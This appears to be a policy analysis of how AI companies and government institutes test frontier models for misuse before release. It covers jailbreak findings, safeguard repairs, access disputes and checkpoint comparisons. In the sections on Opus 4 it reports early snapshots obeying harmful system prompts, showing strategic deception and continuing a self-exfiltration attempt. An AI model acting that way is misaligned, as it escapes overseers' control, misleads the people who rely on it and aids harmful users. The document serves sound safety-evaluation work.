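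The government's reasons are less certain because they come from an unnamed official, who told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official also said the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

The restrictions didn't last long. Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders by June 27, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). Both models were back by July 1. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). To settle the dispute, Anthropic also offered the US government more early access.

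Anthropic had already released both models when the letter arrived, so the controls didn't cut short any testing before launch. But the controls lasted up to 19 days, more than twice as long as any misuse tester is known to have had access to a model before release. A similar order shortly before a release could prevent a foreign institute from testing the model at all.

### Why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1

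Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to approved partners only. The *Financial Times* then reported that UK AISI hadn't received the model for testing before release, although comparable US organizations had. The Next Web repeated the report without independently verifying it.

Anthropic and the British government confirmed very little. Anthropic had not responded when ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* appeared. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, but the quoted statement didn't mention Mythos 5.1. UK officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, but nobody has publicly confirmed that protectionism was why Anthropic reportedly withheld access.

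On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. It would be Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. But on October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) attributes the interruption to a "White House hold". If that is right, a better contract with the companies wouldn't have prevented the interruption.

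Narayan's statement is better evidence about future access than about what happened with Mythos 5.1. It also leaves open how early the institute will receive models and whether it will get unfinished checkpoints.

When one tester loses access, another can't always make up for it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to require independent testing. A British law could pressure a company unwilling to share a model, but it couldn't override a US export order.

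Such orders don't necessarily favor staff over outsiders. As Axios describes it, the June letter based its restrictions on nationality, so it could have applied to foreign biologists on Anthropic's staff and might not have applied to an American biologist at an outside firm.

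## Whether early findings have changed training or safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed models or safeguards after testing them before release. In the clearest case of a change to training, Anthropic staff found the problem, but they apparently weren't the company's misuse experts. Outside testers prompted most of the published fixes to safeguards, sometimes while testing a model that was already public.

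### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

While training Opus 4, Anthropic found that early snapshots obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, which a developer writes before a user starts talking to the model. In simulated settings, snapshots told to act as shopping assistants for illegal markets ordered fentanyl and tried extensively to find weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early snapshots almost always agreed to help developers sell sham medical products.

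Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, but it didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it made several other kinds of changes to the training. The final model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts, and usually only after extensive further manipulation. On the sham medicine test, its compliance fell back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

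Anthropic found a problem in an unfinished model, changed the training over several rounds, and retested. It gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether this took days or months.

The staff who found the problem were doing an alignment assessment, which looks mainly for deception, hidden goals and similar behavior. Anthropic notes that compliance with harmful requests wasn't their main focus, and it doesn't credit a biologist, chemist or security specialist with the discovery. It doesn't take specialist knowledge to see that a model shouldn't help a stranger buy nuclear material. A specialist could have judged whether the model's help would have worked, but Anthropic had good reason to fix the behavior either way.

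Anthropic's most specific example of cooperation with the fine-tuning team concerns child safety. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes answered requests about children in too much detail before it knew what the user intended. Testers worked with the fine-tuning team, and later snapshots did better. This example supports having subject experts test models early, but it provides little evidence about weapons experts.

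Anthropic dealt with a weakness on biology requests by using protections separate from the model. Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a broad set of clearly harmful requests, partly because it was better at biology. When staff reran the biology requests with the new protections switched on, the protections blocked every harmful answer. Because these protections were separate, Anthropic could still have dealt with the weakness if testers had found it fairly late.

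Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying the snapshot even inside Anthropic. Apollo's results largely matched what Anthropic's staff had already seen. Anthropic thought most of the behavior came from the same obedience to harmful instructions, which it hadn't yet fixed in that snapshot.

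Apollo independently confirmed the problem and made a blunt recommendation, but there is no sign that its report prompted the fix. Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar scenarios that the final model behaved about as well as other released models.

### Problems that Anthropic caught later

Anthropic was less successful with two other problems in Opus 4. One was that if the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it usually continued. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added targeted measures only "very late in training". The behavior was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic didn't consider it an immediate threat because it trusted its security to stop any real attempt.

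The other problem began in pretraining, when Anthropic included about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment on deceptive AI. An early checkpoint of Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the fictional model in them. Staff trained the model on better answers to the same prompts, which removed most of the behavior, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for Opus 4. It began marking such transcripts to make them easier to exclude from future training data.

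Anthropic largely fixed the problem it worked on over several rounds and mostly failed to fix the one it addressed at the end. None of this work required expertise in weapons. The comparison isn't controlled, since some behaviors may be harder to train away, but it is some of the best public evidence that the timing of a repair matters.

### How Anthropic responded to Mythos Preview

The early signs that worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview were about its general abilities, which engineers can track through test scores. In response, Anthropic held the 24-hour review before opening the model to staff in February, the first time it had done so. Checking whether a model might damage the company's systems is mainly a job for people who study how models behave.

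The review changed Anthropic's procedure, but the model passed and is not known to have changed as a result. The review couldn't catch everything in a day. After staff had used the model, Anthropic found problems in its safety processes. Late in the evaluation, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

The restricted release depended more on security expertise. Someone had to recognize that the model's attacks on operating systems and browsers used real, previously unknown flaws, and judge how much harm the attacks could do. The cyber results in the system card include work by the Frontier Red Team, which has its own cybersecurity group. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks didn't require the restriction, so the company couldn't make the decision just by applying a rule to the results.

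These experts may not have needed to be employees. Another security specialist can check a working attack fairly easily, and an outside firm with the same model in February would probably have noticed the danger too. But Anthropic also had to find partners that maintain important software and agree with them on terms limiting them to security work. A warning in the last week of March would have left very little time for that.

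Cyber findings led to the biggest change to a release, while the biologists' work mostly supported protections that Anthropic was already using. Anthropic concluded that the risk from novel biological weapons would have remained low, though with substantial uncertainty, even if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone. For known biological weapons, it applied classifiers that it had recently improved.

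### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

Two outside institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have helped change Anthropic's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received access "at various stages of model development". They tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued testing afterward.

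The institutes found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection systems in response to others. One weakness was a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, a much bigger change than blocking one more attack.

They also had some of the usual advantages of staff. Anthropic gave them versions with different levels of protection, documents about the safeguards' design, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The two sides communicated daily during critical phases. Their findings therefore probably reached engineers almost as quickly as those of in-house testers would have.

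Anthropic doesn't report when the institutes found each weakness, how long it took to fix, or whether they confirmed that the fix worked. It also groups together findings from before and after release. The account shows that outsiders' findings led to substantial changes, but not how many of those changes came early.

The institutes' own announcements also leave open whether early findings have changed training or safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI both provided in-depth access, including non-public tools. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. But both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

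### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI has published more about timing. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and work on a computer for its user. UK AISI had begun testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse that May, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They met about once a week. UK AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again.

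UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports over a period that included the August launch of GPT-5. OpenAI changed the product in response to some of them and its enforcement of usage rules in response to others. It also trained some classifiers further. By the end of the period, successful universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. UK AISI considered the protections substantially stronger than before.

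According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), UK AISI's first rounds of testing used o3, a model that was already public, and an earlier set of safeguards, rather than ChatGPT Agent. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but at launch it had not yet given UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

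If UK AISI began on May 1, the earliest possible date, four rounds in the 11 weeks before launch would have taken about 19 days each at most. A staff expert could work faster, completing a quick test-and-fix cycle in five days in the earlier example, but 19-day rounds would still allow several repairs before release. The attacks on o3 also show that outsiders can sometimes find a new product's weaknesses without early access to it, because companies reuse safeguards from one model to the next.

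OpenAI also gave 16 contracted biologists, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, a version of the product before release. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI resolved all 16 before launch, either by fixing the problem or by deciding that the content was allowed. OpenAI doesn't say how many it fixed, so the number could be much smaller than 16.

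CAISI found two security flaws in the same product that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers an agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report, the fastest of the repairs with known dates.

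Early access helped only indirectly here. CAISI had used an early version of ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it found the flaws while testing the released product. The flaws also put the product's users at risk, whereas misuse experts usually worry about what a user might do with the model. OpenAI's repair is good evidence that it can respond quickly to an outsider, but it does little to show that testing before release is necessary.

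### Repairs that UK AISI couldn't confirm

OpenAI's good working relationship with UK AISI didn't guarantee a full cycle of testing and fixes for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted on its own. Experts took six hours to develop the attack.

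OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final protections worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its outside red-teaming campaigns. It described those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so this result doesn't show that the UK AISI jailbreak had stopped working.

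Six hours of testing was enough to find a serious weakness, but more time alone wouldn't have solved the configuration problem, because UK AISI needed another working version before launch. A staff expert could probably have noticed the mistake and asked a colleague for the right version the same day. This is one of the more convincing examples of an advantage for staff. OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by setting aside time to correct and repeat the test.

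UK AISI tested the next family of models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), over several rounds. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before the July launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Repeated access helped OpenAI fix individual weaknesses but did not make the safeguards reliable against new attacks.

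Four private red-teaming organizations also began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3. They worked for more than a month, while CAISI and SecureBio had about a week with other models. All four had access to the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, which helped them find weak points faster than real attackers could. OpenAI says it addressed all four organizations' findings before launch.

OpenAI's internal automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the success rate fell to zero. This retest is better documented than any of the outside cases, but it covers only one attack. Staff designed the search and the repair but did not find the attack themselves.

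### Whether staff were faster than outsiders

The table compares the main cases. A dash means that the company hasn't published the detail.

| Problem | Who found it | Version tested | Change | Time to repair | Result of retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions | Anthropic staff | Early snapshots | Restored data and other training changes | — | Behavior became very rare |
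| Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws | Anthropic staff | Internal versions | Restricted release | Within six weeks | Not applicable |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Early and released versions | Patches and a restructured system | — | — |
| Seven jailbreaks affecting ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | o3 with earlier safeguards | Patches | Four rounds, 11 weeks at most | Further testing still to come at launch |
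| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Released product | Both flaws fixed | One business day | — |
| GPT-5.5 cyber jailbreak | UK AISI | Pre-release version | Several safeguard updates | — | UK AISI couldn't check |
| GPT-5.6 cyber jailbreaks | UK AISI | Pre-release versions | Measures against each reported attack | By launch | New jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 automated jailbreak | OpenAI staff | Pre-release version | Stronger safeguards | — | Success fell from 10% to 0% |

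These cases don't show that problems get fixed faster when staff find them. Neither company says how long it took to fix a problem that its staff found in a model's training or safeguards, and the only fix with an exact time followed an outsider's report. That comparison is unfair to staff, because a security flaw in a live product is urgent and may need only a small software change, while changing how a model behaves can take several rounds of training.

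Staff findings led Anthropic to alter Opus 4's training and restrict the release of Mythos Preview. Findings from outside testers led mainly to changes in classifiers, monitoring and product settings. This fits the view that employees have more influence early in development, when the model is still easy to change. But the companies had mostly asked the outside testers to attack the safeguards, so those testers would have had fewer chances to influence training even if they had started earlier.

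Standing access seems to help outside testers. OpenAI concluded from its work with the institutes that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this, because its testers could learn the system and try again after each repair. But UK AISI also had an established relationship with OpenAI when the GPT-5.5 retest failed, and it later missed Mythos 5.1. Outside testers also need access to the right version while the company can still act on the result.

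Expertise also mattered, though the experts didn't have to be company employees. UK AISI's biological testing team combined knowledge of biosecurity with skill at attacking AI systems. It might have missed many of the attacks without experience of jailbreaks, and might have struggled to judge whether an answer was dangerous without knowing biology. CAISI needed people who understood both AI agents and ordinary software security.

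### Warnings that nobody publishes

All these cases come from companies that chose to publish them, and a company looks better reporting a problem it fixed than a warning its managers ignored. If a company fixed nine problems and dismissed a tenth, its system card might include only the nine. The published cases therefore can't show what share of early findings lead to a change.

Contracts can make ignored warnings harder to discover. The sample terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treat results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published their work after review. But an assessor whose warning OpenAI rejected before launch might still need OpenAI's permission to tell the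 public.

Ignored warnings from employees are probably even less visible than those from outside evaluators, who usually hope to publish something about their work. A staff biologist's message to a training engineer may never leave the company. Many of the staff's successes could also go unreported, because a quick repair to an unfinished checkpoint may seem too routine to mention in a system card. The public cases could therefore understate how useful in-house experts are.

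Companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic admitted that it had left out a dataset and had addressed one of Opus 4's problems too late. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI couldn't confirm the GPT-5.5 repair and expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These admissions make the accounts more credible, but they don't show how many other problems the companies didn't mention.

OpenAI was more open about outside advice when it prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further for harmful purposes. Outside assessors reviewed the company's methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. It also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

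A similar record for misuse testing would make it much easier to compare in-house testers with outside ones. For each serious finding, a company could publish who reported it and when, which version they tested, what the company did, and whether anyone checked the fix. It could leave out the details of the attack and still show which warnings it chose not to act on.

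## Whether tests on an early checkpoint hold for the released model

A company can act on an early finding because the model is still changing, but those changes can make the finding outdated. A biologist who tests a checkpoint three months before launch gives the company time to respond, but by launch the model may be better or worse at the task she tested. If she waits for the release candidate, she tests almost exactly what the public will get but has time for only the quickest tests. Staff and outsiders both face this trade-off.

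### How much a model can change before release

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a model can improve after an early checkpoint. The institute tested an early checkpoint before release and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which UK AISI received later, completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

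Ten attempts are weak evidence. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead on the first attack in about 18% of such comparisons. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) has broader evidence, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It found that the early checkpoint was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they relied on scores from the early checkpoint.

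Training can also lower a score without removing the ability it measures. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and 0.94. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps that earn points. A similar drop could happen between two checkpoints of one model.

A model's abilities can change even when its overall score doesn't. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that an overall score can hide the loss of answers a model used to get right. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 57 of 100 virology questions correctly. The later one may have lost ten easy answers and gained ten hard ones, which could make it more dangerous.

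Test results also depend on the software and instructions around a model, and on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use. In a test of speeding up computer code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with experimental ones. In one set of cyber tests, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, but it acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks models would probably still improve with more.

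Prompting can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI warned that testers may overestimate a model if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they use to score it. An evaluator who compares an early checkpoint with the final model therefore has to use the same prompts, tools and token limits for both. Otherwise she can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from her methods.

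### The human tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran its slow human tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, accepting an older version in exchange for more time.

In one trial, PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. The scoring guide had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

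| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more biologists, who had only the internet, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody wrote a complete plan. The best plans from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures.

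These groups are too small to measure precisely how much the model helped. If one of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview had made six fewer critical errors, the group's average would have fallen by half a point. The Opus 4.5 group did better than the Opus 4.6 group, despite having the older model. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three, so the schedule may explain some of the difference.

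But the result didn't need to be precise. Anthropic would have considered it notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 critical failures. To reach that threshold, the released model would have had to cut the biologists' errors by more than half compared with the earlier snapshot, which is possible but would be a big change.

The expert panel's results were similarly well below the threshold for novel weapons. Crossing it would have required a third of the panel to rate the model's uplift at 4 out of 4, but two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. For known weapons, the median rating of 2 was exactly at the threshold, but testing a slightly different snapshot would have made little practical difference because Anthropic was already applying strict classifiers.

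The result of a second uplift trial depended more on the exact model version. Ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and Anthropic would have treated a single convincing plan as notable. A slightly better model, or one more skilled participant, could therefore change the result more easily than it could change a group average. Outside graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results consistent with those of earlier models.

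Anthropic also wasn't confident it had found every oversight that could have led it to underestimate the model. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. If any of these errors affected the human trials, the company would have had little time to rerun them.

### Whether matching scores mean matching models

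Anthropic ran the human tests on an earlier snapshot, so it compared that snapshot with the released model on automated tests and concluded that the snapshot had "comparable risk-relevant capabilities". This is reasonable, because two snapshots from the same training run should usually be more alike than two different models, and staff knew what had changed between them. The automated tests would probably have revealed a large gap in biological knowledge.

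Automated tests are much less able to reveal a change in how well the model helps people. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores on the two long virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, but critical failures in the protocol trial fell by about a third. Mythos 5's automated scores for known weapons stayed flat or fell, while an outside panel from Deloitte found it more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Two snapshots could therefore get nearly the same automated scores and still differ in how much they help a biologist.

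Outsiders can't check the comparison either, because Anthropic published only the highest score that any snapshot reached on each test. Another reason for caution is that Mythos Preview improved greatly at cyber tasks between checkpoints, though its biological ability may have changed less, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the early checkpoint UK AISI tested was close to the one used in the biology trials.

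For Mythos Preview, the argument was probably good enough, because most of the human results were far from the thresholds. It was weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic again used an earlier helpful-only version for red-teaming and uplift trials, but it expected that version to be "broadly similar" to the final model without directly comparing the two. It also judged Mythos 5 to be near its threshold for novel weapons, so even a modest difference between the versions could change the conclusion.

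Anthropic did run one human exercise on the final Mythos 5. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might be approaching the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic could use the final model because the task was beneficial and didn't trigger refusals. So refusals, as well as lack of time, can stop a company from using the final version in its tests.

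Testers can get around refusals by removing them from the release candidate itself. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of an open Swiss model manually test every release candidate alongside a version with refusals removed. They also give access to outside specialists, including a Swiss government laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Removing refusals may also damage other abilities, but the two versions differ by one known change rather than weeks of training.

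The five plans that Mythos Preview wrote alone scored about as well as the biologists' plans and required no volunteers. Anthropic could also have had a non-refusing version of the release candidate write five plans, then graded them with the same guide. Five plans is a small sample, but this would have tested the ability in question more directly than multiple-choice questions do.

Published standards call for little evidence that results from an early checkpoint hold for the released model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, tells companies that didn't test the final version to estimate how its abilities differ from those of a version they did test. The estimate can be purely qualitative, so a sentence saying the two versions are broadly similar may be enough.

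### A laboratory trial that took eight weeks

Anthropic's protocol trial measured written plans, and the company acknowledges that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off (77 people). Everyone worked alone on five tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus.

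The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is well within what chance would produce.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

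The models changed even during this trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 while it was running, and the AI group received both. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

A company's own researchers could have saved some time by using an unreleased model and telling managers the results as soon as they had them. But they would still have needed to find volunteers, train them in laboratory safety and get approval from an ethics board. Outsiders can also share early results privately, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

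The laboratory work is much harder to shorten. The sessions add up to 156 hours, or about 20 full working days, but morning and afternoon groups shared the laboratory, so full-time work would have required more space. Cells also take days to grow, and using in-house biologists would not change that. If Anthropic had started an eight-week trial on February 24, 2026, the day it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, the last session would have been around April 21, two weeks after the announcement. To finish before the announcement, staff would have had to start with an even earlier checkpoint.

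Such a trial is more useful for interpreting the results of quicker tests. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but gave these beginners little measurable help in completing the core tasks. A company can use that finding when it interprets later models' scores, although it becomes less relevant as models improve and people get better at using them.

### Testing a proxy model

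UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the version the company will release. Outsiders would be making the same tradeoff that Anthropic made with Mythos Preview, but they would know less about what had changed in training. According to UK AISI, how to define similarity and how to validate the results are open scientific questions.

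It has also asked whether quick tests can replace slow ones. Its plan starts with automated tests that take a few days, followed by one or two weeks of more careful work if the results are worrying. Full red-teaming and human studies can take several more weeks. Quick tests could miss a danger that slower ones would reveal. In its argument about Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an early version in place of the final one, and quick tests instead of slow ones to show that the two versions matched.

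To measure similarity better, testers would decide how large a difference would matter before seeing any results. They would then give both versions the same tasks and compare individual answers as well as total scores. They would also need enough questions. If two versions each score 57% on separate sets of 100 questions, the true difference between them could still be about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 questions each, that margin falls to about four points. Using the same questions for both versions usually narrows the margin further.

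Charnock and colleagues worry that outsiders may test something too different from the final product. This problem gets more serious as access gets earlier, so a longer testing window doesn't solve it. Outsiders would need a long period with a proxy for the final model, then a few days with the release candidate.

Outsiders haven't always been able to test for biological risks in either period. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic gave third parties a checkpoint similar to the final model for several other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological ones. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably didn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that this conclusion relied too much on slow, subjective judgments by a few experts, which may become impractical as models improve faster.

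### What to test early and what to repeat

Early tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. If an expert finds a dangerous ability in a checkpoint, the company can start work on protections and look for the same ability in later versions. But if she finds nothing, the ability may still appear in the next round of training, so the release candidate needs a more careful check than it would if she had found something.

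| Type of test | Benefit of starting early | What to do with the release candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Reveal sudden changes during training | Repeat them all with the same tools and prompts |
| Informal expert probing | Finds problems while engineers can still change training | Recheck earlier problems and look for new abilities |
| Uplift trials | May be the only way to finish before release | Repeat a few tasks and compare the answers |
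| Laboratory trials | Help interpret quicker tests | Don't wait for a new trial; use past results with caution |
| Safeguard tests | Give engineers time to fix weaknesses | Test the full set of protections that users will encounter |

Early access helps informal expert probing the most. For uplift trials, the company should use the latest version that leaves enough time to complete them, and be prepared to delay the release if the final checks suggest the model has changed.

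Testing the final version matters most for safeguards, because a new classifier threshold or a configuration mistake like the one with GPT-5.5 can quickly change the results. Outside testers therefore need the company to give them access again just before launch, when it is busiest.
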